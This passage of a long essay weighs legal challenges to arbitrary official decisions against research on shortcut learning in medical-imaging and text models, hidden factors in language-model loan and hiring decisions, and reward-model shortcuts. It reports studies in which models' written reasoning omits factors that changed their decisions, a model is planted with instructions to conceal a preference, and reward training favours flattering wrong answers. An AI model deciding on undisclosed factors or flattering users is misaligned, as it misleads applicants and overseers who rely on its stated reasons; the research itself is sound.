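A list of protected attributes would not have covered either error. No such list includes the number of people who signed a petition, and a rule that only forbids factors does not require an official to consider anything. Adding age to the list might have made matters worse, since the Home Secretary could have said that he was treating children and adults alike.

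According to a summary of *R v. Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte V* by the children's rights organisation CRIN, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1999 that the Home Secretary had no power to set the fifteen-year tariff. British courts then reduced it to eight years, the trial judge's original figure, and the boys left detention in 2001.

### A class of one

The US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause gives people another way to challenge arbitrary treatment. It forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws", and most claims under it allege that the government has disadvantaged a group. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the US Supreme Court confirmed that one person can also bring a claim without belonging to such a group.

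Grace Olech and her husband asked their village to connect their home to the water supply. The village demanded an easement, a right over a 33-foot-wide strip of their land, although it asked other owners for only 15 feet. Three months later it accepted 15 feet. Olech sued, alleging that the village had been punishing the couple for winning an unrelated lawsuit against it. The Court let the case go ahead. Her allegation that the village had intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar position, with no rational basis, was enough even without the alleged spite.

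Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but worried that the rule could turn ordinary zoning mistakes into constitutional violations. Zoning decisions almost always treat one landowner differently from another, and any departure from a clear zoning rule might look irrational. He thought the allegation of ill will distinguished this case from those ordinary mistakes.

Eight years later, the US Supreme Court set a limit in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008). Anup Engquist, a food standards specialist at a state laboratory, had complained repeatedly about a colleague. A new assistant director told a client that Engquist "would be gotten rid of", and gave the colleague a managerial post although Engquist had more experience in the field. She lost her job in a reorganisation in 2002. She claimed discrimination based on her race, sex and national origin, and separately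 claimed that the assistant director and the colleague had acted for arbitrary and malicious reasons.

The jury rejected all three discrimination claims but found for her on the class-of-one claim. It concluded that the men had treated her differently from similar employees without any rational basis. The verdict is unusually direct evidence that a list of protected attributes can miss arbitrary treatment, because the same jury applied both tests to the same facts.

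She still lost that claim. The Court held, by six votes to three, that public employees cannot bring class-of-one claims about how their employers treat them. Chief Justice John Roberts explained that Olech could point to a clear standard, 15 feet, and show that the village had departed from it. He said employment decisions often depend on many personal judgements that are hard to put into words, so managers will inevitably treat similar people differently. He compared this to a traffic officer who can stop only one of many speeding drivers. The driver who is stopped has no claim just because the others got away, though he would if the officer chose him by race or sex. Roberts also worried that governments would have to defend a huge number of such claims, even if few succeeded.

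Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that an official exercises discretion by choosing between rational alternatives. The traffic officer had a good reason to ticket every driver but could not stop them all, so a random choice was acceptable. In Engquist's case, the state had offered no reason for its decision. Stevens also counted about 150 class-of-one cases in public employment since *Olech*, too few to suggest a flood of litigation. The majority's rule is the law, but Stevens's distinction seems sounder for decisions about individuals.

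Neither case is likely to help someone whom a government model refused because of her phone. An agency that runs one formula on every applicant has a clear standard, so its decisions are not much like a manager's personal judgement. But the agency applied that standard to her as it would to any other Android user. Her complaint is that the standard itself is bad, which is closer to Judulang's complaint than to Olech's. She would also have to prove that the agency intentionally treated her differently, which could be difficult if nobody there knew that the model used the phone.

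### Equal pay in Poplar

In *Wednesbury*, Lord Greene did not say what principle the council in *Roberts v Hopwood* had used to set its minimum wage of £4 a week. The council, Poplar in east London, paid the same minimum to men and women. Its statute allowed it to pay such wages as it "may think fit". According to an online summary of the case, the council kept this minimum while the cost of living fell from 176% to 82% above its pre-war level. A government auditor ruled part of the spending unlawful and made named councillors personally liable for £5,000.

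In *Roberts v Hopwood* (1925), the House of Lords upheld the auditor. For Lord Wrenbury, the issue was whether the councillors had acted wholly on grounds they were entitled to consider. The councillors had sworn that a public authority should be a "model employer" and that wages should not depend exclusively on the cost of living. Lord Carson was at first inclined to side with the council, because an appeal judge had thought the wages close to the limit but not over it. He changed his mind after looking at the councillors' reasons as well as the amount. He thought they had disregarded the sharp fall in prices and the nature of the work.

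Lord Atkinson went further and blamed the council's decision on "eccentric principles of socialistic philanthropy" or on a feminist wish for men and women to earn the same, in a passage quoted in London Law Map's *Roberts v Hopwood [1925] AC 578* (2015). London Law Map treats equal pay as one of the House's reasons for its decision, which is too broad, at least for Lord Carson, whose speech does not mention women's pay. But Lord Atkinson, one of the country's most senior judges, did treat equality between men and women as irrelevant to setting a wage, although the statute did not forbid the council to consider it.

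The judges assessed the council's reasons by their own idea of a wage, which was largely the going rate for the work. Where employers generally paid women less, a court that used the going rate to decide which reasons were relevant would bring that inequality into the law. A rule against relying on sex would have had the opposite effect, because Poplar's equal minimum wage for men and women complied with it.

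### Red hair and married women

Lord Greene, in the Court of Appeal, credited the example of the red-haired teacher to Lord Justice Warrington in *Short v Poole Corporation* (1926). In that case, Warrington and two other judges upheld the dismissal of a teacher, Ethel Short. She was one of 22 married women teaching in the elementary schools of Poole, in Dorset, according to Women's Legal Landmarks' *Short v Poole Corporation (1926)*.

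Wellington's *Evening Post* reported the case in January 1926 (Papers Past archive). In 1924 the council gave notice to its married women teachers unless they could show a sufficient reason for staying. It had looked into the finances of Short and her husband, the borough librarian, and decided she had no such reason. Nobody questioned her teaching. In a letter sent through the town clerk, the council justified the policy on the grounds that a married woman's first duty was to her home, which made it impossible for her to teach effectively as well, and that it was unfair for women with husbands to support them to hold posts that unmarried teachers needed.

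Mr Justice Romer, who heard the case first, found these motives "alien and irrelevant" to education and ruled the dismissal invalid. He emphasised that the council had kept some married teachers. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed him. Warrington saw nothing in the policy alien to keeping the schools efficient. He reasoned that the council might want to encourage single women to train by giving them a fair hope of a job, and he thought it had kept some married teachers only to avoid hardship. The judgment quoted in Women's Legal Landmarks would have allowed the council to stop employing women teachers altogether.

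Warrington could easily see that red hair was irrelevant because nobody thought hair colour affected teaching, whereas many people, including the council, thought marriage did. The council's first ground was in effect a prediction about married women as a group, applied to a teacher whose efficiency nobody doubted. A court that accepts any feature supposed to predict performance will have trouble excluding marriage, and a model trained on records from schools that disapproved of married teachers might well learn a correlation between marriage and poor performance.

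Stricter review by the courts would not have reliably protected women. They lost out in *Short*, where the judges accepted the council's view of what was relevant to running schools, and in *Roberts*, where the Lords replaced the council's view of wages with their own. A list of forbidden criteria that included sex and marital status, as American lending law does now, would have protected Ethel Short whatever the judges thought about married women. But someone has to put those attributes on the list, and the marriage bar for teachers in England and Wales did not end until 1944.

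## What do trained models rely on that no list of protected attributes would catch?

The council in Poole explained its policy in a letter, so the judges could argue about whether marriage had anything to do with teaching. A trained model comes with no such explanation. Researchers have found models relying on the way a hospital took an X-ray, on negative words such as "never", and on how often a commenter writes "you", none of which is a protected attribute.

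### How training produces shortcuts

In symbols, the training described earlier looks for the settings θ of a model f that give the smallest average error on N past cases:

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is a case, y_i is its correct answer (the label), and ℓ is the penalty for a bad prediction. The formula doesn't account for why a feature predicts the label, so training tends to make the model use any feature that lowers the penalty, whether it is a symptom or a mark in the corner of the picture.

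*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together versions of this problem that researchers had long known under names such as "dataset bias", and called them shortcut learning. The paper illustrates it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to chance when the shapes appeared in the other corners, because it had learned their positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each separated the stars from the moons in training, so the network could not have determined from those pictures that its designers meant shape.

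Developers usually test a model on a random portion of their data held out from training. That portion contains the same coincidences as the rest, so a model that relies on them still scores well. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that passes this kind of test but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. In one of their examples, a model for detecting pneumonia did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

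Suppose 40 of every 100 patients scanned at hospital A have pneumonia, compared with 10 of every 100 at hospital B, and both hospitals scan the same number of people. A program that reads only the token gives everyone from A the higher risk. The usual score for such a program is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the ranking measure used earlier for credit scores. Here it is the chance that a random patient with pneumonia gets a higher risk than a random patient without it, counting ties as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Since 80% of the patients with pneumonia come from A and 60% of those without it come from B, the program ranks 48% of the pairs correctly. In another 44%, both patients come from the same hospital and tie. The program therefore reaches an AUC of 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70 without using any information about the patients' lungs.

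### Beans, beer and knees

Some shortcuts lead back to protected attributes. Geirhos and colleagues mention an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men and could infer an applicant's sex from the name of an all-women college. But a shortcut can involve almost anything that varies with the label. In December 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling published a deliberately absurd demonstration of this, *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*.

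*Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) describes an experiment on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from 4,789 patients. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study that collected them at five clinics and asked patients about their diet when they enrolled. Researchers trained one small, standard image network to predict from the X-ray alone whether a patient avoided refried beans, and another to predict whether the patient avoided beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The researchers called this a parlour trick because knees don't actually show whether someone avoids either, but they ruled out luck. They attributed the results to shortcuts, such as differences in X-ray equipment and markings that varied by clinic.

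In a related study, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained the same type of network on the same collection to name the clinic an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Patients' characteristics and medical outcomes also differed considerably between clinics. Identifying the clinic therefore gives a network information about the patient, just as the token gave information about pneumonia.

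When the team removed differences due to the clinic or the machine's manufacturer, the networks still found other patterns, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. They could even learn to predict the year of the X-ray. Hill said in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* that this problem "goes beyond bias from clues of race or gender". If a rule-maker banned reliance on the clinic, then the manufacturer and then the year, the next model would probably rely on something else.

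As the researchers acknowledge, a network that can learn to recognise the year or the clinic does not necessarily use that information when trained for another task. The 95% figure shows that this information was available. To show that the beer predictions relied on the clinic, the researchers would have had to change the clinic's traces in an image and see whether the prediction changed.

### Hospitals and scanners in newer models

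Medical researchers have since moved towards foundation models, which learn from huge collections of images before being adapted to a particular disease. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) acknowledges that these models perform better and need fewer examples, but finds that they do not solve shortcut learning. The risk arises when a disease is much more common in one recognisable group of images than in another, as it was with hospitals A and B.

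The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 foundation models on 99,392 small images of tissue from 34 medical centres. Several models organised the images more by centre than by biology. Like the knee study, the review warns that the presence of information in a model's internal features does not by itself prove that the model relies on it. The review also reports an attempt to remove hospital information from one model's features. Most of that information was unnecessary for diagnosis, since the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, close to guessing, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

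*Stable but Wrong* (2026) provides more direct evidence of reliance. The researchers selected real chest X-rays so that each disease class was always paired with one way of taking the picture, without altering any image or diagnosis. Training looked normal, and the model reached 97.9% accuracy on other X-rays with the same link. On X-rays without the link, accuracy fell to about 40%. Because the researchers created this perfect link deliberately, we can infer little about ordinary hospital data from the size of the drop. But the experiment does show that a model can score almost perfectly while its answers depend largely on how someone took the picture.

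Chest drains are a more natural example. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain in the image strongly suggests that condition. In an earlier study, a network for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for the same shortcut in a newer model trained on images and medical text, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. But they also checked five of the images by eye and found that three labelled "no drain" did contain one, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

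### Finding shortcuts in text

The clues in an X-ray can be hard to describe, but those in text are often simple, such as a word or the length of a sentence, so researchers can test them one at a time. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole search for such clues. In their main experiment, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The office never opens on Mondays" contradicts "The office opens every weekday". They trained two older and fairly small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on a large public collection of such pairs.

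The search begins with GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, which receives small batches of sentence pairs without the correct answers. It proposes surface patterns that recur in the pairs but the task does not logically require, such as a negative word in the second sentence. It must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, so that a computer can apply it to thousands of examples. This produced 625 candidates, of which 172 were left after the software merged duplicates and repaired or discarded faulty code.

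The software then compares the patterns with the correct answers in a sample of 5,000 training pairs, holding back 30% of them for later. For each pattern and each answer it runs Fisher's exact test. This gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least that strong if the two were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three possible answers there are 516 tests, so about 26 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold even if every pattern were meaningless. The method therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

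p(k) ≤ (k/m) × 0.05

and keeps the first k results. On average, this holds the share of false findings among the results it keeps to about 5%. Here a p-value had to be below roughly 0.004 to pass. A pattern also had to raise the odds of its answer by at least half, and to pass again on the pairs held back. Ravuru and Srivastava grouped overlapping patterns and kept the ten with the best scores.

So far the method has examined only the data. To test a model, it first checks whether the model gives the wrong answer unusually often on pairs where a pattern is associated with that answer. All ten patterns passed this check on both models. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. For example, "The office never opens on Mondays" might become "The office stays closed on Mondays". The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model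 checks that the correct answer still holds. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, or nearly one, since a rewrite can change other details too. The method counts a pattern as verified if removing it lowers the model's probability for the associated answer by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

Nine of the ten patterns passed on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs. Shared words had the largest effect. If the two sentences had more than two words in common, the models leaned towards "implies", and removing the overlap lowered the probability of that answer by about 15 points. Removing negative words lowered the probability of "contradicts" by about 8 points. A human reviewer checked 100 rewrites, half of them from a second task, and judged that 94 had kept the correct answer.

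The method can detect only patterns that someone can write as a line of code, so it would miss a shortcut based on tone or topic. BERT and RoBERTa are also far smaller than the language models that organisations now use for decisions, and those larger models need their own tests.

### Correlation in the data and use by the model

BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same sentences, so every pattern was equally informative for both, but three of the ten patterns affected only BERT. In one of these, a word such as "there" or "is" in the first sentence was followed by "no" or "none" in the second, and the odds of a contradiction were about five times higher when this pattern was present. Removing it lowered BERT's probability for "contradicts" by around 7 points and had no detectable effect on RoBERTa. Two models can therefore differ in whether they rely on a correlation in their shared training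 data. Similarly, finding in a lender's records that Android users default more often does not by itself show that the lender's model relies on the type of phone.

Ravuru and Srivastava draw the same lesson from the pattern with the strongest correlation, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when this pattern was present, but it failed verification on both models. That failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test had only 27 examples and the average drop of about 7 points was close to the drop for negative words in general. The pattern might well have passed with a larger sample.

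None of the 13 patterns tested on film reviews passed, although words like "terrible" and "superb" correlated strongly with the verdict. The paper treats this result as expected, because the task measures such words. But the rewrites kept each reviewer's opinion, so other words still conveyed it. BERT may rely on opinion words as a whole without depending on any one list of words.

The second task was to decide whether online comments were toxic, and all ten patterns passed on both models. Six of them involved words for groups defined by race, religion or sexual orientation, which a list of protected attributes might have covered. Another was frequent use of "you", which such a list would probably not include. Removing it lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 40 points, though the same rewrites also removed other patterns, which may account for part of the drop.

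The largest effect, about 66 points, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". The method had flagged these words as potentially spurious, but an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. A test like this can show that a model relies on a pattern, but a person has to judge whether it should, given what the decision is for.

### Predictors that keep working

A factor is spurious, as the term is used here, if it stops predicting the outcome when conditions change. Let P(y | s, e) be the probability of outcome y given factor s under conditions e, such as a particular hospital or year. This probability varies with e when s is spurious. The metal token, for example, predicts pneumonia at the hospitals in the training data and may predict nothing elsewhere. A factor is a stable predictor if the probability stays about the same wherever people will use the model. Anyone who wants accurate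 decisions has a reason to remove spurious factors. Accuracy gives no reason to remove a stable predictor, even when it is not a proper basis for a decision.

The German furniture shop's records contain predictors that are stable but doubtful. Among customers with a credit bureau score, 0.94% defaulted. Berg and colleagues found default rates of 1.79% for orders from Android devices, 1.07% for orders from Apple's mobile devices, and 1.97% for orders placed at night. Customers who mistyped their email address defaulted 5.09% of the time, and those who typed their name and address entirely in lower case were more than twice as likely to default as those who used capitals. Combining variables separated customers further. Android users with a Yahoo address defaulted 4.30% of the time, compared with 0.36% for Mac users with an address from T-Online, a more expensive German provider.

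The study tested whether its results could be a coincidence. The researchers fitted their formula to a random half of the customers and used it to predict defaults in the other half, repeating this 100 times, and the AUC fell by less than one percentage point. Controlling for region, month and age barely changed the results. But all these checks used data from a single shop over 15 months, so they resemble the standard test that shortcuts can pass. Customers who returned later provide better evidence of stability. If the website facts had suggested a higher risk than the credit bureau did, the customer's bureau score tended to have fallen by the time they returned, an average of 450 days later. The facts seem to reflect something lasting about people's finances, at least for those who came back.

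These facts may not stay predictive once people know that lenders use them. Berg and colleagues expect that people could change their behaviour if lenders used these facts widely, although a new phone is expensive and careless typing is a hard habit to break. They worry more that everyone else might start to watch all of their own online behaviour. They mention a scoring model from the company Pentaquark that rejected people who wrote a lot about their souls on Facebook, on the theory that such people think about the distant future and neglect present details.

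A lender may fairly hold a missed payment against an applicant because it is something she did with borrowed money, but her phone has no such connection with the loan. This is a better objection to using the phone than the one Sargeant and Magnusson suggest, which is that refusing an Android user penalises her for what she spent on a phone and does not reflect her own likelihood of default. A missed payment is also only a predictor of default. About 98 in 100 Android users at the German shop paid, and most people who have missed a payment presumably repay their next loan too.

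A chest drain should predict a collapsed lung in any hospital that treats the condition with one, so it is a fairly stable predictor. But a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis, so a model that relies on drains fails on the undiagnosed patients a doctor wants to find.

### What better data can fix

A developer can often stop a model from relying on a spurious factor by changing the data so that the factor no longer predicts the answer. Position would become useless if stars and moons appeared in every corner, and so would the token if the X-rays came from many hospitals with similar rates of disease. Adding more data of the same kind is not enough, because most photographs of cows would still show grass.

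Ravuru and Srivastava tried this by resampling. For each verified pattern, they assembled equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments with and without it, then retrained the model's last layer on this balanced set. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments that mentioned each of eight identity groups. BERT's accuracy in the worst of these 16 categories rose from 59% to 72%, while its overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Resampling did not help with the sentence pairs, but a different technique raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points on a test set designed to make shared words misleading. Results vary, but developers can check whether each technique worked by testing the model on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

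Collecting more and cleaner data on phones strengthens the evidence for using them to predict default. Suppose the true default rates are those in the German study, which differ by 0.72 percentage points. With 1,000 customers in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.53 points, so a careful analyst might dismiss the difference as chance. With 100,000 in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.05 points, and the difference is unmistakable.

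Better measurement could weaken that case. If the phone predicts default mainly because it stands in for income, a lender that verifies income may gain little from knowing the phone. The German study had no direct figures for income, so it cannot test this. It does show that a credit bureau score was no substitute for the website facts. The bureau score had a correlation of only about 10% with a score built from those facts, and adding the bureau score to the formula hardly changed their influence.

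A developer could also balance the loan records so that Android and Apple users default equally often in the training data. The phone on its own would then be of little use for predicting defaults in training. But the records would no longer match the lender's real customers, and the model would probably predict their defaults slightly less well. Unlike removing the hospital token shortcut, which improves results at the next hospital, removing the phone shortcut lowers accuracy on every test. Someone must therefore first decide that the model should not rely on the phone, and accept the lower accuracy.

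In judicial review, a public body whose model relies on a spurious factor has a weak defence even if only accuracy matters, because the model will fail when tested under new conditions. But a council that relied on phone type could show that its model predicted well year after year, so the applicant would have to base her case on the purpose of the lending power.

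## Do language models decide on factors they do not mention?

An applicant who wants to argue that her phone has nothing to do with the purpose of a loan must first find out that the model relied on it. Language models seem to make this easier because most can write out their reasoning before they give a decision, in what researchers call a chain of thought. If the chain of thought included every factor that influenced the decision, a court could read it much as the judges in *Venables* read the Home Secretary's letters.

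In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for unverbalised factors, which change a language model's decision although the model does not give them as a reason.

In one example, a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567 asked for $115,486 to buy a motorcycle. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, read two versions of his application. When he described himself as Caucasian, the model wrote that his income was exceptionally high for a janitor, suggested possible fraud and refused the loan. When he described himself as African American, it called the same income strong and approved the loan. The quoted reasons cover his income, job and credit score, which a lender may well be allowed to consider, so a reviewer who read only those reasons would have found little wrong with either decision.

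A single pair is weak evidence because a language model's replies are somewhat random, and Claude might have given two different answers to the same version. The researchers therefore had to compare hundreds or thousands of pairs for each factor.

### How the search works

In the study's three tasks, models decided whether to interview applicants for a software engineering job (1,336 cases), approve loans (2,500 cases) or admit students to a university (1,500 cases). The résumés came from earlier work by Karvonen and Marks, and the researchers generated the loan and university applications from public data. They tested seven models, all from 2025: Google's Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and Claude Sonnet 4.

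For each task, software sorts the cases into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. Another model, OpenAI's o3, uses these 30 cases, without any decisions, to propose factors that might influence a decision. GPT-4.1-mini then rewrites each case as a counterfactual pair, for example the same loan application in formal and casual English. A third model discards factors whose edits also change something else that matters. Unlike Ravuru and Srivastava's method, this one does not need code to define each factor, so it can test loosely defined factors such as tone.

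The model under test then decides both versions of each pair, and the researchers apply McNemar's test to the results. Pairs that get the same answer twice drop out. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the version with the factor succeeds, and c the number in which only the other version does. If the factor has no influence, the remaining differences are due to chance and should go each way about equally often. The test measures the imbalance with

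(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs of loan applications, only the formal version is approved in 80 pairs and only the casual version in 40. The test statistic is (80 − 40)²/(80 + 40), or about 13.3. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large about 26 times in 100,000. Formal wording raises the approval rate by (80 − 40)/1,000, or 4 percentage points.

The study uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors tested. In the loan task, it ran 77 tests on Gemma 3 12B, so a p-value had to be below 0.05/77, or about 0.00065. This correction is stricter than the one in Ravuru and Srivastava's study because it limits the chance of even one false finding. The search runs in stages, starting with 20 cases from each group and doubling the number each time. It stops early if the evidence is overwhelming or if a factor has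 almost no chance of passing, which cuts the cost by about a third.

Another model, GPT-5-mini, judges whether the written reasoning cites the factor as a reason. Merely repeating a fact from the application does not count. The search drops a factor if the tested model cites it in more than 30% of its replies to the original cases, or in more than 30% of the replies where the decision differed between the two versions.

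These filters remove most of the candidates. For Gemma 3 12B in the loan task, o3 proposed 256 factors, and 152 were left after the software removed duplicates and poor edits. Gemma cited 75 of these in its ordinary replies and another 56 in the pairs where its decision changed. Seventeen had no significant effect. The remaining four did affect its decisions, but its reasoning usually did not mention them. Two were versions of the applicant's sex, and the others were the quality of the applicant's English and the formality of their tone.

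A factor that passes the 30% filter may still appear in the reasoning occasionally. In the study's example of an unverbalised preference for Spanish speakers, QwQ-32B listed the applicant's "bilingualism" among its reasons for approving her. The filter also counts a factor as cited when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes noted an applicant's background but said it was irrelevant to the loan. If the background still affected the decision, the study would not have reported it as unverbalised.

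### Tone, grammar and Spanish

The search found 52 effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Some came from different tests of the same attribute, such as changing first names and changing pronouns. Forty-six concerned sex, race, ethnicity or religion, and all 46 favoured women or members of minorities. In hiring, for example, five of the seven models favoured applicants presented as women. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected when they trained models to avoid discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this. A forbidden-attribute rule that lists sex, race and religion already prohibits these effects.

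A list of protected attributes would not name the factors behind the other six effects:

| Factor | Task | Rise in approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| English without errors | Loans | Gemma 3 12B 3.5, Gemma 3 27B 4.8, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.1 |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 12B 3.3, Gemma 3 27B 4.4 |
| Spanish ability | Hiring | QwQ-32B 4.0 |

In the example for English, a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 asked for $3,064 to cover unexpected legal expenses. Gemma 3 12B approved the version in flawless English and refused the one with grammatical errors. Both replies mentioned her low credit score, but in the approval it was outweighed by her low debts and stable profession, while in the refusal it was too low to approve the loan. Across all the pairs in which the decision changed, the model cited the applicant's English only 1% of the time.

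In an example about tone, Gemma 3 27B assessed a loan application from a man with an income of $197,930 who wanted to borrow $73,937 for a holiday. It refused him when he wrote that he had been "pretty good about handling my money" and approved him when he wrote that he had been "diligently managing" his finances. Its response to the casual version described the holiday as a red flag. The two versions may differ in more than tone, because the formal one also says that the holiday is for his family, and the quoted part of the casual one does not.

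The applicant in the earlier example, who filled in her form in lower case with a few typos, might well do worse with these models, although nobody has checked whether typing style predicts repayment among this lender's customers.

To test whether the Spanish result partly reflected ethnicity, the researchers repeated the hiring test with fluency in Spanish, French, German and Mandarin, using 200 pairs for each language and model. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points on all four models tested. French and German had little effect, while Mandarin had a large effect on one model. This suggests that the models responded partly to the ethnic associations of Spanish, not only to the ability to speak another language. But none of these results remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, which had shown the original effect.

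Six effects out of 52 do not show that models mostly rely on protected attributes, because the search focused on factors that existing law already covers. In that search, o3 was instructed to consider what might influence a "malicious or biased human" and to pay special attention to factors such as protected attributes.

The study also leaves out some much larger effects because the models cited them openly. Good English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points in one hiring test, and the model gave it as a reason in 79% of the relevant replies. An address in the employer's city rather than in a distant country added 20 points, and a stated willingness to learn added 18. A factor the model cites openly can still be improper, but a reviewer with a list of permitted factors would at least find it easier to catch.

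### How much the method can find

Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by planting preferences in Gemma 3 27B. For example, they gave the model hidden instructions to approve every applicant with one characteristic, refuse every applicant with the opposite one, and never mention the characteristic. The method detected 34 of 40 such preferences and correctly identified the direction of all 34. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the factor. In 40 further runs, they instructed the model to state its preference openly, and the method correctly filtered out all 40.

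This test was easier than the real task because an instruction to approve every applicant of one kind should have a much larger effect than the few points found elsewhere. The planted factors also came from the method's own list, so the test could not show how often o3 fails to propose a factor that matters.

With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, the test generally has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least 4 or 5 points, so a factor's absence from the results is only modest evidence that a model ignores it. The findings did recur across five separate runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, where the search found an effect of sex every time and effects of English and formal tone four times. About a third of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, but the formula used for those intervals assumes two separate groups, so it probably overstates the uncertainty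 when each case has its own pair. The published intervals for English and tone on the two Gemma models, and for Spanish on QwQ-32B, all exclude zero.

A more serious limit is that many factors are hard to change on their own. The quality check rejected 235 of 556 proposed factors (42%) because the edits changed too much else. In hiring, it rejected 65%. All three attempts to test résumé length failed because the shortened résumés lost achievements and job details. Replacing elite universities with community colleges often changed the level of the degree as well. If a model relied heavily on length or prestige, this method might therefore be unable to establish it.

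The researchers use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair, and leave it to the user to decide which factors are legitimate. A permitted-factor rule settles that question before the test begins. If a lender may consider only income, existing debt and repayment history, formal tone may not count, and nobody has to show that using it harms a protected group. Whether the quality of an applicant's English may count would depend on the task. An employer could reasonably want a software engineer to write clearly, but a lender would struggle to justify letting grammar affect a small loan.

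*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of newer hiring models, applies such a standard by assuming that a résumé with every qualification the job advert requires should at least reach the shortlist. For each of 14 jobs, it built one résumé with only the required qualifications and 14 variants of it, then ran four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, 20 times on each résumé. Fifteen experts checked whether the résumés suited the jobs, and their agreement averaged 81%, which suggests that even a short list of requirements leaves some room for argument about who meets it.

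### How training can reward style

Arcuschin and colleagues did not establish why the Gemma models favoured formal applications. One plausible source of this preference is the stage of training in which developers teach a language model to give answers that people like. Developers ask people to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. People cannot judge every answer the model produces during training, so developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.

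The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

When the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's recorded choices as well as possible.

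*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats the resulting errors as shortcuts, like the hospital tokens in the X-rays. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs, mainly because the longer answers covered the question better. A reward model that measured only length could match this rate by scoring every longer answer 0.85 points higher, a lead that the formula converts to 70%. If most of the chosen answers agreed with the user or had an agreeable tone, a reward model could learn to give higher scores for those features in the same way, and then rank a flattering wrong answer above a blunt correct one.

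Developers next train the language model to earn high scores. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from its earlier behaviour, so the aim is to maximise

average r(x, y) − β × D

where D measures how far the new model's answers differ from the old one's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Take two answers that are equally good and that the old model gave equally often, but one is longer and scores 0.85 points more. If β is 1, the new model gives the longer answer 70% of the time. If β is 0.5, it does so 84% of the time, and if β is 0.1, almost always. A mild tendency in people's choices can thus become a very strong one in the model, even where the extra length adds nothing.

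The paper's remedy, PRISM, adds penalties to the reward model's training. One grows when the scores correlate with features such as length or tone. Ye and colleagues report that PRISM made reward models more accurate on new kinds of data and reduced reliance on shortcuts in the language models trained with them. But developers have to choose which features to penalise, so a shortcut that nobody thought of would remain, as it would under a forbidden-attribute rule. Length can also indicate quality when a question needs a long answer, and a penalty that is too strong could remove that information along with the shortcut.

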